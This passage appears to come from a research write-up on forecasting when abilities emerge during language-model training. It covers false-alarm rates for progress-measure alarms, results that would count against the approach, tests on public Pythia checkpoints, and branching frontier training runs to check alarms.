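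In the illustrative design, each task has 20 blocked runs at each of the three test sizes. If none of the 60 produces a false alarm, the average false-alarm rate across sizes is below 5%. At any one size, though, 20 clean runs show only that the rate is below about 14%. A researcher who cares most about the largest models should put more of the blocked runs at that size, even though those runs cost the most.

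The formula also assumes that future runs resemble the blocked ones. Testing new seeds can't reveal a problem that arises only with different data, like the one Howe found with a new language. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when a developer watches many abilities. With 20 independent alarms at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm during a run is 64%.

### Results that would count against the approach

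Researchers could test whether a measure chosen on small models works on larger ones. To make the test fair, they should say beforehand how many measures they will try and what counts as success.

Several results in the illustrative design would count against the approach. The alarms might miss abilities in the larger models or go off in blocked runs. The forecast intervals might contain too few of the events. If their true coverage is 90%, there is only about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer of 20 events fall inside them. The alarms might also work but give no more notice than the probability of the right answer, which would leave little practical reason to look inside the model.

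Failed interventions would weaken the causal claim more. If biasing attention raises the previous-token score early but the ability appears no sooner than with the random bias, that precursor does not control the timing. It might still be necessary, with some later component determining the timing.

The pattern of failures would also matter. If the specific measures carry over to 256 million parameters and the general one doesn't, that supports applying mechanisms found in small models to larger ones. If every measure works only after researchers refit its alarm level at each size, progress measures may still describe training well, but they can't give warning for the first model trained at a new size. If measurements every 50 steps show the precursor rising as abruptly as the ability, the measure doesn't meet the smoothness requirement for that ability.

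### Public checkpoints and single frontier runs

Researchers could run a small version of this test without new training by using the same Pythia runs as Baherwani and colleagues. They could choose a measure on the models with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters, then apply it unchanged to the 20 runs at 160 and 410 million. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when each ability appeared. This assumes that a model keeps giving the right answer once it has learned it, which they checked. A forecasting test would have to go through all the checkpoints in order, because an alarm could go off at any of them.

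The public checkpoints are widely spaced, which limits this test to abilities that appear late and at widely different times. Every larger model learned the repetition task, so researchers can use these models to find missed alarms on that task but not false ones. The smaller models that never learned it can't replace blocked runs, because their training may have ended too soon. Retraining short stretches of a public run, as Chen and colleagues did with small Pythia models, could provide closer checkpoints and allow changes to the training data, with much less compute than a full run.

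Howe argues that blocked runs are possible in principle even for developers with a single frontier run, and that a library of them is the most useful thing these developers could take from the work. In practice, a developer could train small models on the same data with many seeds, set the alarms, and record dated forecasts for several abilities before the large run begins. The number of correct forecasts would give some idea of reliability. But the forecasts would not be independent, because one unexpected change in training speed could make them all wrong.

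After an alarm, a developer could also branch the large run by briefly training a copy of the model on data without the examples that the ability seems to require. Five branches, each lasting 1% of the full run, would add 5% to the training compute. They could show whether removing the examples prevents the ability, but they start too late to test whether the alarm would have gone off without those examples.

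Branches would also help developers check alarms they have acted on. Suppose an alarm warns of a dangerous ability, the developer changes the training data, and the ability never appears. The change may have prevented it, or the alarm may have been false. The only way to find out is to continue training a copy of the model on the original data, in secure conditions, and see whether the ability forms.
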